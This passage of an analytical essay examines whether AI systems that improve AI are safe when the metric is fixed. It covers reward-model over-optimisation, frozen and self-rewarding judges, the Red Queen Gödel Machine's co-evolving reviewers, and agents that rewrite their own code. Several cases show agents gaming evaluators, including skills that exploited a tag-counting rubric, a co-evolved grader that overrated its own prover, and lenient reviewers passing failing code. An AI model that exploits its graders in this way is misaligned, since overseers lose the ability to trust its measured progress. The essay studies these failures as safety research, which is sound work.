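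Human grades were too expensive for the number of measurements that they needed, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In both cases the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy never changed. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward follows

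$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula only on values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, the best of 148 gains 1.00, and the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75.

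Random errors in the proxy explain part of the gap. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky noise. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of an apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind can shrink true gains but cannot make the true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the real errors must behave differently. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. A larger language model did not over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one, though one might expect it to exploit the proxy more.

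Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. In their model, the true gain Δ has an upper limit of roughly

$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread in true quality between answers, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of known answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is d², the amount of optimisation. Once K exceeds log(pM), optimising harder has no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Since K for best-of-n sampling is about log n − 1, the number of answers worth comparing for each prompt grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons behind the judge.

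Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best true reward grew roughly with √log M, which rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. These results make Chen and colleagues' claim about the judge's quality measurable for one kind of judge. But in both studies the "true" reward came from another model, and neither measured over-optimisation against people's preferences.

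### Whether a frozen judge satisfies the argument

A frozen reward model can satisfy the fixed-objective argument's premises about who sets the metric and who can change it. People supplied the comparisons it was trained on, engineers fixed its weights before the search started, and the searcher receives only scores. A frozen language model with a rubric satisfies these premises less clearly, because its training shaped much of the standard it applies. Both judges are fixed before the search and cannot be changed by the searcher, but their scores may not match the facts they are meant to measure, and accuracy is not among the argument's premises. The factory's search for a crack detector would still qualify for the exemption if its human labels were replaced by a judge that passes 40 cracked parts.

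Self-rewarding training fails on timing and access, at least for the inner objective. The model uses the same weights to generate answers and grade them, so every update also changes the judge. Weston and Foerster classify the objective as something the system can change under self-evaluation and self-reward. That category also includes Constitutional AI, where the reward model stays fixed during the final training, so a ban based on their categories would treat fixed and changing judges alike.

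A defender of the exemption could argue that self-grading only trains the model, while something else determines which version to keep. Yuan and colleagues' experiment worked this way. They saved a version of the model every 200 training steps and chose between versions by having Claude 2, a separate model from Anthropic, compare their answers. On this view, the self-grades were an inner objective, like a learned loss, and the outer objective was a frozen outside judge. The argument for exemption would then cover their set-up, but only because they added that check. A team that used the model's own grades to decide when to stop would have no fixed metric.

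Defenders of model judges also point out that human graders make mistakes. Aouad and colleagues' results partly support them. In some of their tests, random noise made 33.6% of the labels differ from the true preference, and the same slow growth appeared, though with a somewhat looser fit. A judge can be useful without always being right, and Chen and colleagues note that judges and people agree about 80% of the time on a standard test. But this defence does not cover shared errors, which the search in the factory followed even though it tolerated random ones.

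Human labels can have the same defect. If inspectors cannot see faint cracks in photographs, they will also pass the cracked parts, and candidates trained on their labels will learn to do the same. A check therefore gives better grounding when its errors are unrelated to the candidates', as when inspectors cut open a sample of parts. A judge built from the same model as the candidates is the worst choice for this purpose, and a human grader is usually, but not always, better.

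The other defence is that a frozen judge can be audited, which is an advantage over people. Inspectors get tired and change their minds, whereas an unchanged model can regrade the same answers a year later, and its owners can test it on thousands of cases. Choosing the right cases makes the audit much more efficient. In the factory, the judge that passes 40 cracked parts classifies 9,940 images as sound, and an inspector who checked 500 of them at random would have about a 13% chance of finding no cracks. The most sensitive candidate flags 1,025 of those images, and 35 of the flagged images show cracks. An inspector who checked 100 of the flagged images at random would have only about a 3% chance of finding no cracks.

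This works because the images stay the same. When a model judges free text, auditing it on ordinary answers reveals little about how well it grades the unusual ones that a long search finds. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on ordinary comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, which suggests that such audits have some value. But their proxies were also frozen, and the true reward still fell. People need to grade the answers the search selects, and repeat this as the search continues.

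Checking a model's verdicts reliably against human judgment takes more human effort than developers usually report. To confirm their model's verdicts, Yuan and two other authors of the paper compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote them. With 50 comparisons, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large failure, but not the gradual leniency that appeared in Meta-Rewarding.

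## Evaluators that evolve with the systems they score

A frozen model judge can stop being useful before a search ends. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) used the same model reviewer throughout one search for AI agents that write research papers. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish good changes to the agent from bad ones.

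Their main system instead replaces the reviewer as the writers improve. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, Cambridge doctoral student Alex Iacob explains why: a test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it", and so limits how far anything trained against it can improve. This system is a harder case for premise 2, that the searcher cannot change the metric, than a learned loss or a learned reward. With those, people could still choose between candidates by accuracy or return, but here the search produces the evaluators that choose between them.

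### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

The system builds an archive of workspaces, which are folders of program files. Each workspace contains one or more task agents, an evaluator that grades their work, and a meta-agent that edits the files. In the paper-writing experiment, the task agent is a writer and the evaluator is a reviewer. Each starts as a single call to a language model with a short prompt.

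1. People supply the first workspace, and the software freezes a copy of its evaluator.
2. The software grows and tests the archive. Sometimes it picks a workspace whose descendants have done well and has the meta-agent write an altered copy. Otherwise it tests a workspace that is already there. The frozen reviewer scores the writers' papers, while human decisions on other papers score the reviewers.
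3. At a checkpoint, the software compares the frozen evaluator with challengers, which are the evaluators in other workspaces. It scores them all on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known right answers.
4. The evaluator with the best anchor score takes over, and a tie leaves the old one in place. The software freezes the winner until the next checkpoint.
5. After a replacement, the software erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and ranks the archive again. Scores that did not depend on it, such as test results, stay.

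Checkpoints come at evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, so the last checkpoint came at evaluation 8,192 and the evaluator stayed the same for the final third of the run. Doubling the gaps between checkpoints also limits the bookkeeping over the whole search to at most two old scores per evaluation in the budget.

The erasure in step 5 matters because scores from different evaluators are not comparable. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted nine of writer A's ten papers, and the strict reviewer that replaces it accepts five of writer B's ten. Without erasure, writer A would rank above writer B even if the strict reviewer would accept only two of A's papers. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, replacing an evaluator barely changed the archive's ranking, and replacements eventually stopped as outdated scores accumulated.

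The standard for a right answer depends on the task. For papers, the anchor consists of human-written papers with accept or reject decisions. For mathematical proofs, people graded the examples. In one of two coding experiments, the anchor contains code changes that human reviewers accepted or rejected. In the other, the label is an objective outcome, whether a change passed a benchmark's tests.

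The anchor score is a deliberately cautious estimate of an evaluator's accuracy. Given the number of examples the evaluator has judged correctly (S) and incorrectly (F), its true accuracy exceeds the score with 95% probability. Formally, the score is the 5% point of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F. A challenger that gets five out of five right scores only 0.61, because such a short record could be due to luck. An incumbent that gets 80 out of 100 right scores about 0.73 and keeps its place.

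Between checkpoints, the set-up meets the conditions of the fixed-objective argument fairly well, because the evaluator does not change and the meta-agent never sees the validation results that rank the workspaces. Over the whole run it does not, because the meta-agent writes the standard. The first reviewer prompt contained only an instruction to read carefully and make a decision for a top conference. One evolved prompt, which no person wrote, sensibly requires a clear contribution, sound methods, a proper comparison with earlier work and evidence for every claim, and includes a warning against being impressed by fluent writing.

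### What a replacement guarantees

Let Q(e) be the share of anchor examples that evaluator e judges correctly, and suppose that the measured score of every candidate is within η of its Q. Iacob and colleagues prove that picking the highest measured score then gives

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \max_{e} Q(e) - 2\eta \;\ge\; Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

If η = 0.02, an old evaluator that is right on 84% of the examples could have a measured score as low as 82%. A challenger with a true accuracy of 80.1% could then measure 82.1% and replace it. A challenger below 80% could not, so a replacement lowers accuracy by at most four percentage points. With exact measurement, η is zero and accuracy on the anchor never falls.

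The four-point limit applies to each replacement, so losses can add up. If every comparison includes only the current evaluator and newer challengers, five replacements could lower accuracy by 20 points in the worst case. If the original evaluator stays in every comparison, accuracy can't end more than four points below where it started, because the limit is measured from the best candidate present.

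For anchors of about 100 examples, η = 0.02 is also optimistic. The evaluator with 80 right answers out of 100 has a cautious score more than seven points below its actual accuracy, and with an η of that size the bound would permit a loss of about 15 points. This overstates the risk, because caution lowers the scores of two evaluators with equally long records by similar amounts, which mostly cancel. A more serious limit is that Q covers only the examples in the anchor. The bound does not apply to how the new evaluator grades work unlike those examples, and it will grade papers by AI writers, while people wrote the papers in the anchor.

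### The results and who judged them

The baseline in the main comparisons is HGM-H, which runs nearly the same kind of search but keeps its evaluators fixed. HGM-H combines two earlier self-improving systems, HyperAgents and the Huxley–Gödel Machine. Each comparison uses one search per method.

Iacob and colleagues kept 28 of the 113 programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark for the final test, which they scored with the benchmark's own tests. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the co-evolved coder passed 23 tasks (82.1%) and the baseline's evolved coder passed 21 (75.0%). Astra in a simple standard set-up passed 68.8% on average. At high effort, the co-evolved coder passed 24 tasks and the baseline's coder passed 23.

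Better reviewing probably did not produce even the two-task lead. The search had replaced its code reviewer three times when the winning coder appeared, and every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the failing code changes it saw. Iacob and colleagues concede that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The final reviewer was much stricter. On code changes that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewer, but it also accepted only 47% of the passing ones, compared with 89%. The coder's lead may have come from edits to code it shared with the reviewer, or from chance on a small test.

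Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, is also scored by tests. The co-evolved coder passed 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%), and the baseline passed 116 (69.9%).

The largest gain came in paper writing, which has no test. Each writer produced 100 papers from titles and abstracts, and four model reviewers decided whether to accept them. The reviewers were a hand-engineered prompt from Sakana AI, a reviewer from the published HyperAgents system (DGM-H), the baseline's own reviewer (HGM-H), and one that evolved in the Red Queen search. The table also shows how each reviewer judged 100 human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted.

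| Model reviewer | Agrees with human decisions | Accepts human-written papers | Accepts baseline writer's papers | Accepts best co-evolved writer's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 63% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| DGM-H | 73% | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Red Queen | 80% | 32% | 10% | 31% |
| HGM-H | 88% | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Average | | | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best writer needed about five times as much search as the baseline, but an earlier one from the same run reached 38.8% with about as much search as the baseline. Without the Red Queen reviewer, which might have been biased towards the co-evolved writer, the averages are 25.7% and 43.7%, so the gain does not depend on that reviewer. But no person read any of the papers, so the experiment shows only that model reviewers rate the co-evolved writer's papers higher, and researchers have documented that such reviewers can err in the same direction.

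The proof-writing results give a reason to take that worry seriously. Three model graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, the baseline 3.73 and a hand-built pipeline 4.07. One grader, which had evolved alongside the winning prover, gave it about 4.9 on average and full marks on 60% of its proofs. The other two gave it 4.03 on average and full marks on 40% and 45%. For every other prover, all three graders awarded full marks equally often. A search that partly selects for proofs its own grader overrates would produce this pattern, though 20 problems are too few to be sure. Without the co-evolved grader's scores, the winning prover still beat the baseline (3.60) but only matched the hand-built pipeline (4.08).

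A further experiment changed the criterion without a learned evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, much as GPT-4 did in *Eureka*. A fixed program trained the robot on each reward and scored its walking by a measure that the reward could not affect. In some searches, obstacles appeared after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. In others, the robot always walked on open ground. Iacob and colleagues ran five searches of each kind, then had the best agents write rewards for jumping, a task absent from both. The agents from the obstacle searches did better. The criterion changed twice during those searches, but people had written every stage beforehand. A search can therefore fail the requirement of a constant criterion and still satisfy premise 2.

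### A metric grown from ten examples

The Red Queen anchors hold about a hundred examples each, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with ten in *Who Grades the Grader?*. Their metric uses simple logic to combine small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as a program that crashes when run. An answer may fail if any detector finds a fault, or only if at least two out of three do.

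The search adds and removes detectors. When the current metric passes answers that it should have failed, a language model groups the mistakes and writes a new detector. The detector enters only if it fires on at least half of those mistakes and stays silent on known good answers, and the software later retires it if it adds nothing. Whole metrics then compete on

$$S(e) = A_{\text{dev}}(e)\cdot A_{\text{train}}(e)^{w} - \lambda\, C(e)$$

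A_dev is agreement with labels on the ten reference tasks. A teacher model produces these labels by comparing answers with a model solution. A_train is agreement with the majority of the detectors on a large unlabelled set. C is the size of the metric, and w and λ are small constants.

The second factor can outweigh accuracy on the reference tasks. Suppose w is 0.25 and the size penalty is negligible. A metric that matches nine of the ten labels but agrees with the majority on 41% of the unlabelled answers scores 0.72, while one that matches only eight but always agrees with the majority scores 0.80. A model wrote many of those detectors, so their consensus is partly a product of the search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues include the second factor for a good reason, since a metric could otherwise memorise ten examples and behave erratically elsewhere.

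Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept a separate audit set that the metric had no access to, with unit tests for programs and correct database results for queries. They then used the metric to grade an agent's practice tasks while the agent built up a library of skills. They report that the agent kept 88–110% of the improvement it would have made with the true tests or the best available rubric. On the coding and database tasks, this is stronger evidence than scores from a panel of model judges, because real tests measured the result. However, the agent's software also used the audit set to decide when to undo changes to the skill library, so the true tests could still reverse the worst mistakes.

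Two failures show what the safeguards were for. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues switched off the rules that tie the metric to its reference tasks, it collapsed into a detector that no longer measured anything useful. Switching off the rules for admitting and retiring detectors did not have this effect. In report writing, where no true test exists, the agent developed skills that exploited a part of the rubric that counted tags. A stronger model outside the loop detected this by comparing the new reports with the old ones. Adding one detector fixed the problem, and a task-aware judge then preferred the new reports in 77% of the pairs where it reached a verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the stronger model also needed correcting.

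### Agents that build an evaluator, which people then freeze

If agents could build reliable evaluators unaided, the human role in the loop would matter less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *EvalResearchBench*. Nine AI agents each had three hours, $100 for their own reasoning and $100 for trials to build a cheap test suite of at least 100 questions that would rank 13 AI models as 14 established benchmarks do. Each agent could see the scores of four of the models on six of the benchmarks. The researchers then froze each suite, ran it on all 13 models, and compared the results with all 14 benchmarks, including the eight for which the agent had seen no scores.

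| Evaluator | Pairs of models in the right order | Agreement on the scores themselves (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordering (Grok 4.7) | 74.9% | 22.6 |
| Best score agreement (GPT-6 Astra) | 69.5% | 22.8 |
| 120 public questions, drawn under quotas that people set | 68.3% | 13.1 |

Guessing would put half the pairs in the right order, and disagreement among the established benchmarks limits the best possible score to about 91%. The best agent scored about three-fifths of the way between these two figures. Only four of the eight suites that completed the assessment ordered the models better than the public questions did on the same models. On coding, the public questions ordered 75% of pairs correctly and the best agent 72%, although the public sample covered one model fewer.

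Fable 5.1, the agent with the best score agreement on the visible benchmarks, did not lead on the hidden ones. Some failures had mundane causes, such as one suite using up its budget before testing every model, and Grok's giving nearly all the weight for professional work to six of twenty questions. Each agent had only one attempt, so their overall performance is more informative than their ranking, which means little. An evaluator that misorders one pair in four would often keep the wrong version in a long search, and successive versions of one system are probably harder to tell apart than thirteen different models.

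These frozen suites would satisfy premise 2, because nothing can change them once the search starts. They fail premise 1, because an agent chose the questions, graders and weights. People supplied the benchmarks that the suites were supposed to imitate.

### What people still set, and what they do not

In the Red Queen system, people choose the anchor, write the rule that promotes the best scorer on it, and decide which outcomes the software erases. In the DeepSWE runs, the meta-agent could edit every file in the workspace, including its own code, but not the scoring program. These restrictions have some effect. In a small comparison, reviewers that the search could replace agreed with the anchor about 95% of the time, compared with 78% where the reviewer stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues reserve the open-ended label for systems that revise their own criteria and have no fixed external anchor.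 By that definition, the Red Queen system meets only the first condition.

The anchor, however, grades only the reviewers and graders, not the writers and provers. A workspace's score is an average over its agents, so in the paper experiment half of it comes from the reviewer's record and half from the seated reviewer's opinion of the writer. No human label enters the writer's half directly. This is less of a problem for the coders, because tests score them regardless of what the code reviewer says.

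Outputs of the search can also become part of the criterion. Iacob and colleagues noticed that the baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate at which it accepted human ones. They therefore had the software collect the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and reward the next generation of reviewers for rejecting them. The score for a candidate reviewer becomes

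$$Q_P(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{+}(e) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_{-}(e) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_P(e)$$

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers it accepts, p₋ the share of bad anchor papers it rejects, and r_P the share of the collected AI papers it rejects. A reviewer that is right on 90% of both kinds of anchor paper but rejects only 20% of the AI papers scores 0.725. One that manages 80% on all three scores 0.80, and wins although it agrees less with people.

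The rule treats every collected AI paper as bad, so the next reviewer would earn credit for rejecting even an excellent one. The reviewer the search picked before the rule took effect agreed with human decisions on 84% of test papers, and the one it picked afterwards agreed on 80%. The later reviewer's figures imply that it accepted about 31 of the 50 papers people had accepted and only about one of the 50 they had rejected. It now accepts human and AI papers at similar rates, which Iacob and colleagues present as calibration. Equal rates would be fair only if the two sets of papers were equally good, and nobody has checked whether they are.

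The guarantee also weakens because the collection changes at each replacement, so a reviewer's score can shift by up to a quarter even when the reviewer stays the same. With η = 0.02, the bound allows the combined score to fall by up to 0.29 from one checkpoint to the next, instead of 0.04.

### Whether people always fix an outermost criterion

A defender of the exemption can accept all this and still argue that people fixed the objective in advance. If evaluators change, some rule decides when they change. If that rule can change too, another rule governs it, and the chain has to end in a criterion that people wrote before the search began. On this view, premise 2 was always about that outermost criterion, so the Red Queen search satisfies the premise.

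This does not hold for every possible system. People do write the first rule, but it stays fixed only if they keep the program from changing it. If Iacob and colleagues had put the replacement rule in the workspace, the meta-agent could have rewritten it, and the human version would have governed only the early replacements. The interpreter that runs the code would stay the same, but it does not determine what counts as better.

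The reply is true of the systems that researchers have described, but some only barely satisfy it. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves while it works on a single task, without outside labels or scores. One part does the work and another inspects it, for example by opening a spreadsheet and checking the totals. A language model acting as editor proposes changes to both parts' instructions. When it proposes new instructions for the inspecting part, a reviewing model compares the old and new inspection reports on the same work, and the software adopts the change only if the reviewing model prefers the new report regardless of which report it sees first. People fixed the instructions of the editor and the reviewing model, the acceptance rules, the permissions and the model weights.

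On 600 office-automation tasks, the agent passed 37.0%, against 22.3% for one attempt by the same model. A search that could see the true scores reached 42.6%, so the agent got about 70% of the possible gain without human labels. Freezing the inspector's instructions lowered the result to 35.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Lin and colleagues also tested a version of the Red Queen system, which scored 33.7%, but they had to remove its labelled anchor, so the result is not evidence against the original. The outermost criterion in their own system is a human-written request for a language model to say which of two reports has better evidence, with the standard for better evidence left to the model.

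*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* uses one model to write grading criteria for each question and a small frozen model to apply them. Criteria are rewarded when they lead the frozen model to rank a pair of answers correctly, but the pairs come entirely from the outputs of the model being trained. People set the procedure for making the pairs but did not judge which answer in any pair was better.

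| System | What people fixed | What the search changed | What scored the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen, coding | Tests, anchor, replacement rule | Coder and code reviewer | Tests |
| Red Queen, papers | Human decisions on other papers, replacement rule | Writer, reviewer, and a quarter of the score for reviewers | Four model reviewers |
| *Who Grades the Grader?* | Ten reference tasks, selection formula, audit set | Metric and skills | Tests, or a rubric and a model judge |
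| *Verify by Doing* | Instructions and rules for accepting changes | Instructions for working and for inspecting | Benchmark scores that the agent never saw |

The reply holds in every row, so it can't distinguish between them. A more useful question is how far the fixed part determines which candidate wins. It matters a good deal for the coders in the table, because a coder that fails the tests scores badly however lenient its reviewer is. It matters much less for the writers. The reviewer that agreed best with human decisions, at 88%, accepted 86% of the co-evolved writer's papers, while a reviewer that agreed 80% of the time accepted 31%. Selecting on the human anchor alone would have favored the more lenient reviewer, and the anchor could not be used to measure this difference in leniency because it contained no AI-written papers. The collected AI papers, which came from the search itself,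 shifted the choice toward the stricter reviewer.

All four reviewers preferred the co-evolved writer to the baseline's writer, so a defender could argue that changing the reviewer would have altered how many papers passed but not which of the two writers won. This agreement is weaker support if the reviewers favor the same kind of prose. A defender could also point out that the anchor prevents a failure that *DecoEvo* describes, in which a grading rubric evolves to give the current system a higher score and the apparent progress comes from an easier test. Scoring its writer leniently does not help a Red Queen reviewer take over, because that depends only on the anchor and the collected papers.

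Researchers who build such systems expect the fixed part to have less control over time. In a blog post on an earlier version, Iacob and colleagues explain that tying evaluators to fixed human labels also limits them to what those labels can measure. They want to add richer objectives, with the labels "demoted from target to guardrail", but say some ground truth must remain to keep the system from diverging.

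An anchor can also become outdated without being changed. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that as developers build model judges into their systems, the outputs drift towards what the judges recognise, and checking a judge against a fixed human reference stops being meaningful. She proposes that people take part in every evaluation cycle and produce new material for rechecking both the systems and the judges. In the paper experiment, that would mean asking people to grade some of the AI-written papers after each replacement and adding the grades to the anchor. The criterion would then change more often than it does now, and people would control more of it. An exemption that required an unchanging metric would exclude that search but cover the one whose frozen reviewer accepted all 75 papers.

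## What a fixed metric does not prevent

According to premise 3 of the fixed-objective argument, the danger of AI that improves AI comes from the power to redefine improvement. The Red Queen system has some of that power, because its search replaces its own evaluators. Most earlier self-improving agents have none, because their builders choose a benchmark, keep it where the agents cannot edit it, and let the agents rewrite themselves to score better on it. If premise 3 is right, these agents should be about as worrying as a program that tunes a crack detector.

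### Agents that rewrite their own code

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for real AI systems, so recent designs make the change first and then check a benchmark score.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) starts with a program that improves other programs. It applies this program to the program's own source code and compares the results using executable tests (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*). Suppose the first version raises the scores of some practice programs by 10 points on average. If it then writes a new version of itself that raises them by 14 points, the new version becomes the improver. The language model that both versions call stays the same.

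Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and organises its work. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs and adds one new feature to its own code. The software tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code. Agents may change their tools, prompts and working methods, but not the language model, the benchmark or the rule for picking agents.

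Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On the full Polyglot set it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores matter less than the rise. The agents' changes included finer tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine of making several attempts and having another model pick the best. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent write every change, progress soon tapered off, so part of the gain came from agents becoming better at changing agents.

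People had fixed the benchmark used to select agents, but the agents' gains also carried over to tasks outside it. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, double the starting agent's share. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

The rule for picking agents does not simply favour the highest score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, use a closely similar rule, which gives each agent the weight

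$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-\bar{\alpha})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is its score, ᾱ the average of the three best scores, and n the number of working offspring it already has. The software picks agents with probability proportional to w. Suppose the three best agents score 50%, 48% and 46%, so ᾱ is 48%. The top agent, with four offspring, gets a weight of 0.11. An agent that scores only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.14, so the software is more likely to build on the weaker one. People wrote this rule and the agents cannot change it, but "keep the best scorer" would be a poor description of it.

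The Huxley–Gödel Machine instead ranks an agent by the combined scores of all its descendants. Its name refers to Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as a way of approximating the Gödel machine. Suppose agent A scores 45% and its three offspring average 38%, while agent B scores 35% and its three offspring average 45%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, and the Huxley–Gödel Machine would favour B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the software has to estimate the measure, and the estimate changes as it tests more descendants. An agent could therefore rank high early in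 a search and low at the end, even if nobody changed the benchmark.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot alter the human-written step that turns test results into instructions for the next change. In HyperAgents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead merged the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program that can edit both.

| System | What the agents may edit | What they cannot edit |
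|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that improves programs | Language model, tests |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their own tools, prompts and workflow | Language model, benchmark, rule for picking agents, step that writes the instructions |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | Their own code | Benchmark, measure for picking agents |
| HyperAgents | Their whole program, including the part that proposes changes | Language model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking agents |

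On the full Polyglot set, HyperAgents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The agents' accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer. The starting score of zero exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed to answer in the required format. When the agents wrote reward functions for a simulated robot, their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward that directly optimised the evaluation measure.

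Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents had become better at improving things, which is the experiment that bears most on premise 3. They froze the part that proposes changes and gave it 50 rounds to write agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original version had a median gain of zero, while the version that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards gained 0.63. Transferring only the part that proposes changes gave a gain of 0.62, and transferring only the part that does tasks gave 0.10. The search had produced a better improver even though the evaluator was fixed throughout.

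The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.63 reflects learning how to present an answer. When both versions could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved version reached 0.64 and the original 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. Still, the agents improved their own means of improvement under a metric that people chose and the agents could not change. This counts as recursive self-improvement under the definition that Pu and colleagues use, in which a system revises its own update procedure, and it would also qualify for the fixed-objective exemption.

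HyperAgents is probably harmless today, but for reasons other than a fixed metric. For example, it runs in a sandbox and cannot retrain its language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this for later because of the cost and complexity. A fixed benchmark would not prevent agents from doing this.

*From Grind to Grasp*, by Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind, even makes a fixed outer evaluation part of its test for recursive improvement. The HyperAgents transfer result partly meets that test because it is a larger improvement from the same 50 rounds, although Sunehag wants such gains to continue over a chain of generations. He also shows that a fixed target limits one kind of progress. If an improvement of a given size takes 100 steps at first, successors can reduce that number at most 99 times. After that, the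 chain can continue only if the gains get larger or the inputs change, and a fixed evaluator allows both.

### When the fixed metric is a broad one

A crack detector cannot score above 100%, so a search for better ones eventually cannot raise the score any further. This ceiling is a safeguard when the benchmark is narrow. Language modelling leaves much more room for improvement. Its usual score is the average number of bits needed to encode each piece of unseen text using the model's predictions. This is one bit per piece if the model always gives the actual next piece a probability of 50%, and two bits if it always gives it 25%.

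People can fix next-token prediction error as a metric as firmly as balanced accuracy. But to lower it, a model has to get better at predicting the next step of a proof, the next line of a program and the next sentence of a chemistry textbook. Developers first train large language models on essentially this objective, then use them for writing, translation, analysis and programming. Fixing such a metric therefore determines very little about what the selected model will be able to do.

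Karpathy's autoresearch is a search of this type. Its agent edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps changes that lower the model's language-modelling score. An analyst cited in *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the *Fortune* article on the experiment, describes three components: one file the agent may modify, one metric it can test objectively, and a time limit for each experiment. Karpathy also wrote a plain text file that told the agent what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. The code for the model and its training process was 630 lines long.

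Some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of automated machine learning. He answered that neural architecture search, as it used to work, was "totally useless by comparison", because his system used a language model that could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The critics have a point, because the two-level formula for automated machine learning also describes autoresearch, with λ standing for the training code and M for the language-modelling score. Karpathy has a point too, because Λ, the range of settings, has grown from a list typed by an engineer to nearly any code that fits in the file.

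If the fixed-objective argument is right, the exemption should cover autoresearch. Karpathy chose the metric beforehand, and the agent cannot change it as long as the scoring code sits outside the file it may edit. Kahn also points out that the agent was working on a much smaller model rather than on itself, so its gains did not make it a better researcher.

Karpathy expects every leading AI laboratory to adopt the method used in his experiment, with swarms of agents tuning small models, passing the most promising ideas on to larger ones, and humans contributing "on the edges" if they wish. A laboratory could do all this with one human-set metric that nobody can alter, while working on the successor to the model that runs the agents. *A Narrow Path* would bar AI from a major role in this kind of work. An exemption based only on who set the metric would therefore allow the main thing the plan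 is trying to stop. Karpathy's own experiment was harmless because the model was small, not because the metric was fixed.

How much time a fixed metric saves in such work depends on what was slowing the work down. Sunehag counts human and machine work separately and notes that a round of improvement takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Suppose a round needs 30 hours of a researcher's time and 10 hours of computing, so it takes at least 30 hours. If an agent cuts the researcher's work to 2 hours but doubles the computing to 20, the round can finish in 20 hours. Running more computers in parallel would then shorten it further, which was not possible while the researcher was the bottleneck.

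### How a long search wears a metric out

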